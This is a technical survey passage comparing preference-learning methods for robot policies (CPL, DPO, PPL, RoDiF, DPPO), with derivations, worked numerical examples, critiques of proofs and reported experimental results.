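However, CPL gives every action in a segment the same weight, apart from discounting. If the arm fumbles briefly in a clip that the person preferred overall, the update makes the fumble more probable along with the good moves. Only other comparisons in which the rejected clip contains a similar fumble can correct this. Reward models have the same difficulty dividing credit among the steps of a clip.

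### Why the free constant disappears

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of a learned reward. In a policy, however, no constant other than 0 can be added to the log-probability of every action in a state, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For example, if a state has two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, adding 0.5 to both log-probabilities changes the probabilities to 1.15 and 0.49, which sum to 1.65.

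An algorithm could in principle learn the advantage itself and enforce the same condition, that exp(A(s,a)/α) sum to 1 over all actions in every state. For a robot arm whose action is four continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral over all possible movements, and Hejna and colleagues consider the constraint intractable for large neural networks. Training a policy avoids the problem because policy networks already output a probability distribution.

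Knox and colleagues tried a simpler way to correct learned advantages. They subtracted the highest learned advantage in each state from the advantages of all actions there, so that the best action always scores 0. In 90 small grid worlds, reinforcement learning on the shifted advantages performed exactly as well as picking the action with the highest advantage. They still advise against the shift, because it can change which policies are optimal if people's preferences are actually based on partial return.

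CPL can fail in a similar way if people simply like clips in which the gripper is near the handle, whatever it does there. A reward model can represent this preference by giving every action near the handle a high reward, but a policy can't, because its probabilities rank the actions within a state and don't measure whether one state is better than another. CPL would instead raise the probability of whatever actions the arm happened to take near the handle. The normalisation that removes the free constant therefore makes CPL depend more on the regret model being right.

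### When CPL finds the right policy

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons and the person chooses according to the regret model, with its logistic noise. The optimal policy here is the one that maximizes the person's reward plus the policy's entropy.

The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. With unlimited data, this must hold for every possible pair of segments. Write Â for α log π̂, the advantage implied by the fitted policy π̂, and A(σ) for the discounted sum of advantages over a segment. Matching probabilities then require

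$$\hat A(\sigma^1)-\hat A(\sigma^0)=A^*(\sigma^1)-A^*(\sigma^0)\quad\text{for all }\sigma^1,\sigma^0$$

So far, Â could still differ from A\* by a constant. The proof rules this out by summing over every possible last action in a segment. Because exp(A/α) sums to 1 over actions in every state for both the fitted and the true advantage, the last step drops out of both sides. Repeating this shortens the segments until the two advantages must agree for every action.

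As written, this argument works only for γ = 1. Discounting multiplies the last advantage in a segment of L steps by γ to the power L − 1, and the exponentials of these scaled advantages no longer sum to 1. Comparing two segments that differ only in their last action repairs the proof. The other terms cancel, so the fitted policy must give those two actions the same ratio of probabilities as the optimal policy does. The ratios between all the actions in a state determine their probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For example, if pulling is three times as probable as letting go and there are no other actions, the probabilities must be 0.75 and 0.25.

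The repaired argument for the theorem relies on comparisons between segments that share every step but one, but in a real dataset of robot movements two segments will hardly ever share even a single state exactly. With limited data, many different policies can fit the comparisons equally well, so CPL needs a regulariser to choose among them.

The policy must also be flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. The Meta-World experiments used a Gaussian policy of fixed width centered on one predicted action, so its log-probability is, up to constants, the negative squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. If a robot arm can get around an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the optimal policy under the entropy bonus has two peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Haarnoja and colleagues developed their method because they considered Gaussian policies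 too limited for such cases.

The discount factor γ in the loss has to match the one underlying the person's preferences. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it hard to communicate theirs, and suggest that an algorithm might learn it instead. In their CPL experiments they set γ to 1, which weights all steps in a segment equally. The theorem also takes α as given.

The requirement that people choose by regret has drawn a more basic objection. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL does not use regret at all, because regret should depend on the policy that produced the segment. CPL scores an action by Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), which assumes optimal behaviour after the action. They would replace Q\* with Q^π, the expected return if the policy π that made the clip carries on. In the maximum-entropy setting, they prove that the resulting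 score for each step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\big(\log\pi^*(a|s)-\bar D(\pi,\pi^*;s,a)\big)$$

The extra term D̄ is the discounted sum of how much π differs from the optimal policy in the states that follow. It is 0 if π is optimal, and the score then equals CPL's.

Their example has two states. People prefer the first when the optimal policy produced the clips, because that policy earns more reward starting from that state, and the second when a weaker policy produced them. If the dataset does not record which policy produced each clip, the comparisons contradict each other, and the contradiction can only be fitted as random noise. The objection matters most for datasets that mix clips from good and bad policies.

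The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Knox and colleagues, like CPL, define regret as the negated sum of optimal advantages. The substantive question is whether someone who watches a clumsy robot reach a good position gives it credit for the position or expects it to fumble next. If they expect a fumble, Cho and colleagues have the better model, which resembles the one Assmus and colleagues assume for SP3O. Their experiments cannot answer this question, because a computer generated the preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts their formulation to language models and argues that regret remains a suitable objective even when chance plays no part.

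### Optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for limited data, which they call consistency. The advantage implied by CPL's policy is the optimal advantage for some reward function, no matter how few comparisons CPL is trained on.

For any policy π̂ that gives every action a positive probability, the proof constructs the reward r(s,a) = α log π̂(a|s). The maximum-entropy objective for a policy π then adds up the terms α log π̂(a|s) − α log π(a|s). In each state, the average of these terms under π is −α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π̂, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the distributions are equal, so π̂ is the best policy for this reward.

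Consistency rules out fitted advantages that no reward could produce, which are a real risk when a network learns advantages without the normalisation. But the construction does not use the comparisons, so it works just as well for an untrained policy or one trained with every preference label reversed. Hejna and colleagues add that more preference data can only improve the implied estimate of the person's reward. The proposition does not establish this, and a small batch of noisy answers could easily make the estimate worse.

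Even a policy that matches the person's optimal policy exactly does not reveal their reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with a given maximum-entropy policy are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the optimal value function for that reward. In a task that never ends, for example, with γ = 0.9 and v equal to 20 everywhere, the last two terms add 2 to every reward. A state in which the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 could therefore have rewards of −0.36 and −1.20, or equally well 1.64 and 0.80.

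Cao and colleagues also count how much the policy leaves undetermined. A world with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 rewards. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, because the fourth probability follows from the other three, so 100 numbers remain free. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same family of rewards and picks one member by a least-squares rule, a convention that reveals nothing more about the person. Under the regret model, more comparisons would not narrow the family, because every reward in it implies the same advantages and therefore the same choices.

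The missing information hardly matters for a robot that will keep doing the same task in the same surroundings, because the robot needs only the policy. But if the surroundings change, for example because the drawer becomes stiffer or an obstacle appears, the person's true reward would still determine the best behaviour, while α log π̂ might reward movements that made sense only before the change. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from optimal policies under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, but CPL learns a single policy for one discount factor and one environment.

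### Rankings and long segments

People can also rank several segments at once. For this, Hejna and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With S(σ) short for S_π(σ) under the policy in training, and the segments numbered from best to worst, the loss for one ranking is

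$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(\alpha S(\sigma^k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(\alpha S(\sigma^j)\big)}$$

For K = 2 this is the ordinary CPL loss. Suppose, with α = γ = 1, that a person ranks three segments from best to worst, and that their action probabilities under the policy multiply to 0.42, 0.20 and 0.12 respectively. The first choice has a predicted probability of 0.42/0.74 = 0.57 and the second 0.20/0.32 = 0.63. Their product is 0.35, so the loss is −log 0.35 = 1.04.

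Each fraction in the formula has the same form as InfoNCE, a contrastive learning loss that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Contrastive methods train a network to score a matching example above a set of non-matching ones. In CPL, the matching example is the segment that the person ranked higher, the non-matching ones are all those ranked below it, and the score is the sum of log-probabilities under the policy. CPL takes its name from this similarity. Hejna and colleagues also expected CPL to scale well because contrastive losses had already worked on very large datasets and networks, although success in learning to represent images does not guarantee success in controlling a robot.

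A ranking of ten segments yields 45 pairwise comparisons. Hejna and colleagues used all the pairs within each training batch when learning from images, which helped slightly on some tasks. Using all the pairs assumes that preferences are transitive. Preferences computed from regret scores always are, but a person may prefer the first segment to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

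CPL needs a lot of memory when segments are long. It has to evaluate the policy at every step of both segments before it can calculate P, whereas behaviour cloning can train on individual steps drawn from anywhere in the dataset. The usual training software stores the intermediate results for all those steps until it has computed the gradient. In the Meta-World experiments, a batch of 96 comparisons between 64-step segments contained 12,288 states. For camera images, Hejna and colleagues reduced the batch to 48 or 32 comparisons, which still meant 6,144 or 4,096 images per update. An engineer could save memory by calculating P first and then processing the steps in smaller groups, since 1 − P is the only part of the gradient that links the steps, but the policy network would have to process every step twice.

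## Objectives that compare the policy with a reference policy

CPL scores an action by its log-probability under the policy being trained, while direct preference optimization (DPO) scores it by how much the policy has raised or lowered that probability relative to a fixed reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where a person chooses between two responses to the same prompt. The reference policy is meant to keep training from spoiling the model's existing ability to write fluent text. It can serve the same purpose for robot policies that start from behaviour cloning. But the derivation of DPO requires both responses to share a prompt, and two clips of a robot rarely start from the same state.

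### One prompt and two responses

Let x be the prompt, y a response and r(x,y) the person's hidden reward for the whole response. The usual goal in training a language model on human preferences is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, and β sets its weight. In training with a reward model, this penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. It also keeps the policy from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

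Written out, the goal is the average over π of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). As in the derivation of CPL, this quantity must be the same for every response at the maximum. Calling the constant β log Z(x) and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. DPO then puts a trainable policy in place of π\* and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, where σ is the logistic function:

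$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big)$$

Suppose that β = 1 and that the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.1 and response B a probability of 0.4. Training then raises A's probability to 0.2 and leaves B's at 0.4. The policy still produces B twice as often as A, but DPO predicts that the person prefers A with a probability of 2/3, because A's probability has doubled relative to the reference policy and B's hasn't changed. The CPL score would give 1/3. Under DPO, a response can have the higher reward and still be less likely, if the reference policy rarely produces it.

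The reference policy does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-ratio. As in CPL, each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference policy affects only the weight of each comparison, which is the probability the formula gave to the rejected response being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The loss does not measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy on responses outside the comparisons.

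The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is correct in the sense that β log(π_θ/π_ref) is a reward for a whole response. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any reward can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, so DPO loses no generality by skipping the separate reward model. In the paper's tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

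### When the clips start in different places

Applying DPO to robot segments requires the same derivation for many steps. Let the penalty for leaving the reference policy now apply at every step, and let V\* and Q\* count future penalties as well as future rewards. The optimal advantage of an action is then

$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

If every action has a certain result, Q\*(s_t,a_t) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

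$$A^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

In the discounted sum over the k steps of a segment, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, as in the formula for regret:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^kV^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0)$$

The left side, a sum of log-ratios, is the quantity a policy can express. If people judge segments by regret, they judge by this same quantity, so no boundary values have to cancel. If they judge by partial return, the log-ratios predict their choices only when the boundary values are the same for both segments. Coincidences aside, this requires the segments to start in the same state and to have equal end values. Letting both segments run until the task is over meets the second condition, because no reward remains after that point.

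A small example with γ = 1 and a temperature of 1 shows how much this matters. Each cell of the table gives the number for clip 1, then the number for clip 2.

| | Return | V\* at start | V\* at end | Summed A\* | Clip 1 preferred, judging by return | Clip 1 preferred, judging by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starts and ends | 4, 1 | 9, 6 | 4, 5 | −1, 0 | 95% | 27% |
| Same start, different ends | 4, 1 | 9, 9 | 4, 5 | −1, −3 | 95% | 88% |
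| Same start, both finish the task | 4, 1 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | −5, −8 | 95% | 95% |

In the top row, clip 1 starts in a promising position and wastes some of that advantage, while clip 2 starts in a poor position and loses nothing. A person who judges the clips by total reward picks clip 1 almost every time. An algorithm that fits log-ratios to this choice makes the actions in clip 1 more probable, including the wasteful ones, which the optimal policy would make less probable than the reference policy does. In this example, starting both clips from the same position removes most of this error, and letting both continue until the task is finished removes the rest.

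Text responses meet both conditions. A language model writes a response one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Adding a given token always produces the same longer text, and both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to their end. DPO on whole responses therefore corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where it makes no difference whether people judge by return or regret.

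Random transitions add another difference between return and regret. The advantage then contains the average value of the next state, but a clip shows only one of the possible next states. The two sides of the equation no longer match, and the gap is luck:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t+\gamma^kV^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0)=\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

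A policy's log-ratios depend only on states and actions, so they cannot reflect luck. Suppose the task ends after the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and an even gamble on winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so someone who judges by regret prefers it 62 per cent of the time. Someone who judges by return prefers it nearly always after a win and hardly ever after a loss, or 50 per cent of the time overall. From these return-based preferences, DPO would rate the two actions as equally good, even if the prize were 1,000. This problem remains even when the two segments share a start and finish.

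### DPO with many steps

Hejna and colleagues give the many-step loss as a variant of CPL. It replaces every log-probability with a log-ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=-\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+|s_t^+)}-\beta\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-|s_t^-)}\Big)$$

DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long, start from the same state and end the task. Because there is no next state, the advantage is r(s,a) − V\*(s), and V\*(s) cancels just as Z(x) did. Plain CPL is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability. The reference policy's terms then have the same sum for any two segments of equal length, so they cancel.

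The two-step example used earlier for CPL also shows the effect of a reference policy. Before the update, the probabilities of the preferred actions multiplied to 0.20 and those of the rejected actions to 0.30. Afterwards, the products were 0.42 and 0.12. If the policy before the update is the reference policy and β = 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice rises from 0.50 to 0.84, compared with 0.40 to 0.78 under CPL. The initial policy's preference for the rejected segment lowers the predicted probability under CPL but cancels out in the log-ratio version.

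The derivation assumes that people judge behaviour by an advantage that penalises any departure from the reference policy. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this might happen when people see only a fixed set of behaviours and do not imagine much beyond them. But the assumption can lead to odd predictions. Suppose two one-step clips both show the arm pulling the drawer handle, and in both the soft value is 8.0 for pulling and 7.4 for letting go. The reference policy pulls 90 per cent of the time in the state shown in one clip and 10 per cent of the time in the state shown in the other. With β = 1, the formula predicts that 62 per cent of people will prefer the clip in which the reference policy rarely pulls, although the arm does equally well in both. With β = 0.1, the figure is 55 per cent. People who have never seen the reference policy have no reason to choose this way, so β should be small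 here for the same reason that α should be small in CPL.

Hejna and colleagues trained the reference policy by behaviour cloning. They computed the preferences from the maximum-entropy advantage, which does not match the loss's assumption. They reported that the variant still worked in many settings, but chose plain CPL as their main version because it performed well more consistently.

### Which policy made the clip

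CPL and its log-ratio variant both ignore which policy made a segment, which Cho and colleagues object to. Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), stores each segment with the policy that produced it, π_b. It uses their corrected score for each step, log π_θ − D̄, where D̄ now measures how far π_b differs from the trained policy in the states that follow. PPL adds up these scores over each segment, multiplies the difference between the two totals by α and puts the result in the usual logistic loss. This pulls the trained policy towards the policy that made the preferred segment and pushes it away from the one that made the rejected segment.

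Computing D̄ exactly would mean running the old policy again from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead reuse the rest of the recorded segment and average over the next L steps:

$$\bar D\approx\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_b(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}$$

With L = 0 there is no correction and PPL is the same as CPL.

This shortcut changes what the policy labels can do. The term log π_b does not depend on θ, so it affects only how much weight a comparison gets, like the reference policy in DPO. The other terms are log-probabilities that CPL already counts. An action at least L steps into a segment contributes once as itself and L more times, with a weight of 1/L, through the look-ahead of the steps before it. It therefore counts twice, while the opening actions count between once and twice. (An appendix writes the score with exact divergences between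 the policies, and in that form the labels would also change the direction of the update.)

When the policy that produced a segment is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume that it took the recorded actions with certainty. This makes log π_b equal to 0, and PPL becomes CPL with almost double the α and less emphasis on the first few steps. On data from a single policy, this version did only slightly worse than PPL with true policy labels, so much of PPL's gain there may come from the weighting rather than the labels. PPL and CPL both ran with α = 0.1, so running CPL with α = 0.2 would have been a useful check. On data from several policies, the assumed labels did much worse than the true ones, which is better evidence that the labels help.

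The main experiment covered six Meta-World tasks. One pair of datasets came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and another pair added runs from a policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The "dense" datasets compare every segment with every other, while the "sparse" ones use each segment in a single comparison. The three baselines were CPL, behaviour cloning with a final stage of training on preferred segments only, and P-IQL, which learns a reward model from the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

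| Data | Cloning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One policy, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Two policies, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Two policies, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL succeeded more often than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and more often than P-IQL in 14. A large part of its lead over CPL comes from bin picking, where PPL's success rate was 84 per cent and CPL's was 18 per cent on the sparse data from two policies.

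These results are better evidence for PPL than for the theory behind it. If the theory is right, mixing policies should hurt CPL most, but PPL's lead over CPL grew only from 17–21 points on data from one policy to 23–26 points on data from two. The preference labels are a bigger problem for the theory, because Cho and colleagues modelled their labelling on the procedure of Hejna and colleagues, which scores a segment by its summed optimal advantages, regardless of which policy produced it. CPL assumes that labels are produced in exactly this way, so PPL's better results can't come from a more accurate model of the labels.

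PPL's lead also almost disappeared on the datasets that CPL's developers had released. PPL averaged 65 per cent on dense comparisons and 63 on sparse ones, while a rerun of CPL averaged 64 and 62. The newer datasets include the steps after a task has succeeded, which the original ones cut out, and their labels are probably noisier because they come from a value estimate with less training on the data. CPL seems to be more sensitive to such details than PPL.

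Labels are easy to get in online training because the learner generates the segments itself. On five Meta-World tasks, online PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, a reward-model method with a pretraining stage, while using 8.8 per cent as many parameters. Cho and colleagues report that their online method is quite sensitive to which segments it selects for comparison.

### Policies that build an action by removing noise

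All of these losses require the probability of a recorded action, which has a simple formula for a Gaussian policy. Diffusion policies are popular in robotics partly because, unlike a single Gaussian, they can represent several good ways of doing a task. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them in K rounds. In each round, a neural network predicts the remaining noise, and the policy draws a slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian around the corrected value. The final version, a⁰, is the action, or often a plan for the next several actions.

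Every single round has a probability that is easy to compute, but the final action does not. The same action can result from infinitely many sequences of intermediate versions, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(a^0|s)=\int p(a^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)\;da^1\cdots da^K$$

With a neural network inside each factor, this integral has no usable formula, so neither the CPL score nor the DPO log-ratio is available.

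Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, avoid the integral by changing what counts as an action. The state now consists of the robot's surroundings and the starting noise, and the action is the entire chain of later versions. The reward still depends only on the last one. The log-probability of a chain is just a sum over its rounds:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{chain}|s,a^K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)$$

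The rest of the derivation is the same as DPO's, with chains in place of responses. The approach requires saving the intermediate versions while the robot acts, so it can't use ordinary human demonstrations. Vatsa and colleagues consider it more accurate than an earlier method by Shan and colleagues (2024), which replaces the log-probability with an approximate bound.

The argument is weaker when extended from actions to whole trajectories. The value of the state cancels when two chains start from the same state, but people compare trajectories. Vatsa and colleagues therefore assume that every step of the preferred trajectory is probably better than the step at the same moment in the rejected one, and they apply the logistic formula to each pair of steps separately. After a few moments the two robots are in different states, so the value no longer cancels. Assuming that people judge by regret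 could fix this, as it does for CPL, but if someone preferred a trajectory for its neat finish, that doesn't show that its step 12 was better. The log-ratio form of CPL adds up the steps before comparing trajectories, so it needs only the total to be better.

### Wrong labels

Preference labels can be wrong because people press the wrong button, get tired or disagree with each other. To protect against this, RoDiF starts by treating each possible setting of the policy's parameters as a point in a space. Each comparison cuts the space in two and keeps the settings that rank the pair the way the label does. The setting that matches the person's wishes survives every cut if all the labels are right, but a single wrong label removes it permanently.

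RoDiF instead counts each comparison as one vote for every setting that agrees with it. It keeps the settings that receive at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the votes, where ρ is the largest share of wrong labels the user expects. If one of three comparisons is wrong, the right setting still gets two votes, which meets a threshold of two. Vatsa and colleagues prove that RoDiF always keeps the right setting if ρ is large enough. It may also keep many bad settings, so the proof does not show that training will find the right one.

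To make training possible, they replace each yes-or-no vote with a logistic function of the difference in log-ratios, Δ. For M pairs of trajectories with T steps each, and leaving out a scaling factor close to 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(\Delta_{i,t})-(1-\rho)MT\Big)$$

Because RoDiF uses soft votes, a few wrong labels do little harm. Suppose a label strongly conflicts with the policy, with Δ = −4. The DPO loss gives this comparison a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum. The slope of the soft vote at the same point is only 0.018, so the comparison has almost no effect on training with RoDiF. The drawback is that a correct label has equally little effect if the policy has not yet learned to match it and conflicts with it this strongly.

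Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks that a robot can complete in more than one way. For each task, they chose a preferred way, such as passing the obstacles on the left or sorting the red block before the blue one, and fine-tuned a diffusion policy to favour it. The table shows how often, in per cent, the robot used the preferred way before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with different shares of wrong labels.

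| Task | Before | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Pushing blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sorting blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Aligning a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stacking blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, RoDiF kept most of its gain on obstacle avoidance and block pushing, and roughly 60 per cent of it on sorting and stacking. Task success changed little. With 30 per cent wrong labels, it rose from 78 to 84 per cent on obstacle avoidance and fell from 58 to 54 per cent on pushing. The box-aligning robot succeeded in 5 per cent of runs before training and 8 to 12 per cent afterwards, so its high figures mostly reflect how it behaves in failed runs.

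The wrong labels were easier to handle than real mistakes tend to be, because they were chosen at random. The researchers sorted trajectories into winners and losers rather than comparing them pair by pair, then paired every winner with every loser and reversed a share of the pairs. For obstacle avoidance, 20 winners and 20 losers made 400 pairs. With 30 per cent of these reversed, a winner still wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons and has only about a 2 per cent chance of losing most of them. A real rater who misjudges a trajectory once will probably misjudge it in the same way in other comparisons, so the wrong labels for that trajectory would agree with each other.

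For obstacle avoidance and pushing, the researchers also set ρ according to the share of labels they had reversed, using 0.3 for 20 per cent and 0.4 for 30 per cent. A real project would have to guess this share. The researchers kept ρ at 0.45 on the other three tasks, which is a fairer test. Two of those three tasks had the smallest improvements over the original policy.

With correct labels, the ordinary DPO loss on the same chains did about as well as RoDiF, but it did increasingly worse than RoDiF as the share of wrong labels grew. Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three DPO variants from language-model research, apparently on obstacle avoidance, since RoDiF's scores match those for that task. With 30 per cent wrong labels, the best variant, CPO, followed the preferred route in 71 per cent of runs, against 84 per cent for RoDiF. Another variant, IPO, scored 47 per cent with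 20 per cent wrong labels and 58 per cent with 30 per cent, which suggests that chance has a large effect on these figures. None of the methods compared learns a reward model, so the experiments don't show whether using one would have worked just as well with wrong labels.

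## Methods that keep a preference predictor or value function but no reward model

CPL and the DPO-style methods learn only a policy, and their losses use only segments that someone has compared. Most robot datasets contain far more behaviour, and a reward model can use the rest by scoring every recorded step. Three methods from 2023 use the uncompared behaviour without a reward model by training another network in addition to the policy. In DPPO, this network predicts which of two segments a person would choose. In inverse preference learning (IPL), it learns action values, and in offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), it learns to summarise a trajectory in a few numbers. IPL keeps the usual assumption about reward in full.

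### The distance between a policy and a segment

An and colleagues built DPPO on distances between actions instead of probabilities. For a segment of L steps, the distance from the policy is

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac1L\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert\big]$$

Here ã is an action the policy would take in the recorded state, and the bars denote straight-line distance. If the recorded action moves the robot arm's gripper by 0.5 along one axis and the policy's action would move it by 0.3, with no other difference, that step contributes 0.2 to the average.

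Training should bring the policy closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. DPPO puts the negated distances, written d⁺ and d⁻, into the familiar logistic formula and maximises the logarithm:

$$s=\log\frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}=-\log\big(1+e^{\,d^+-d^-}\big)$$

A policy at distance d⁺ = 0.2 from the preferred segment and d⁻ = 0.6 from the rejected one scores −log(1 + e^(−0.4)), or −0.513. With the distances swapped it scores −0.913, and with equal distances −0.693. When the two distances differ a lot, the score is close to −max(0, d⁺ − d⁻), so it is nearly 0 for a policy much closer to the preferred segment. The paper omits the minus sign from this approximation, which would reward the policy for resembling the rejected segment.

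The result depends only on the difference between the distances. Distances of 1.2 and 1.6 also give −0.513, so the policy could move away from both segments without penalty. An and colleagues counter this with a factor λ that shrinks the rejected segment's distance.

An and colleagues assume only that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one, and they do not derive the score from a theory of how people judge. Yet their formula is very close to CPL's. Their policy is deterministic, so it outputs a single action μ(s) in each state. A comparable CPL policy would have a probability density that falls off as e^(−‖a − μ(s)‖) around the same action. Its log-density is the negated distance minus a constant, and the constant cancels between segments of equal length. With γ = 1 and α = 1/L, CPL's loss on a comparison is then exactly −s. Leaving λ aside, DPPO therefore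 fits a comparison just as CPL would with this policy, and it can fail in the same way if people simply like clips in which the gripper is near the handle.

The Gaussian policies in the CPL experiments use squared distance, so a recorded action affects the update more the farther it is from the policy's own action. In DPPO, all steps of a segment affect the update equally, which should make DPPO less sensitive to a few odd actions in a recording.

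Distance is a poor measure when two different actions are equally good. Suppose half the preferred segments pass an obstacle on the left, with an action of −1 along one axis, and half pass it on the right, with +1. Any action from −1 to +1 has an average distance of 1 from them, as does a policy that picks left or right at random, so driving straight at the obstacle is no worse by this measure than driving round it. Rejected segments in which the robot hits the obstacle can make driving straight score worse, but only if the data contain them.

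The measure also weights every part of an action equally. An error of 0.3 adds the same amount to the distance whether it is in finger force, where it might make the arm lose its grip on the drawer handle, or in sideways movement, where it might not matter. A policy with learned probabilities could allow less error in the force than in the movement.

### Predicting the answers that nobody gave

DPPO could train on the human comparisons alone. To use the unlabelled recordings as well, An and colleagues first train a preference predictor P̂ on the 100 to 500 human answers. It is a small transformer that turns each step of a segment into a vector, pools the vectors and produces a preference score. Its loss has two terms:

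$$\mathcal{L}(\hat P)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat P[\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-]\big]+\nu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P[\sigma\succ\sigma']-0.5\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the human answers. The second compares a segment σ from the unlabelled recordings with σ′, which is σ shifted along the same trajectory by a random number of steps. The shift has a standard deviation of 20 steps and the segments are 100 steps long, so on average the two share about 84 steps. A person could hardly tell them apart, but An and colleagues found that a predictor trained without the second term sometimes gave one a much higher probability of being preferred. Before weighting by ν, this term is 0.16 for a prediction of 90 per cent and 0.0025 for one of 55 per cent.

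This smoothness term requires no human effort, so it is attractive when answers are scarce. But it could make the predictor less accurate when something important happens in the few steps that the segments don't share. If a walking robot falls over during those steps, people would have a clear preference, but the term would still pull the prediction towards 50 per cent.

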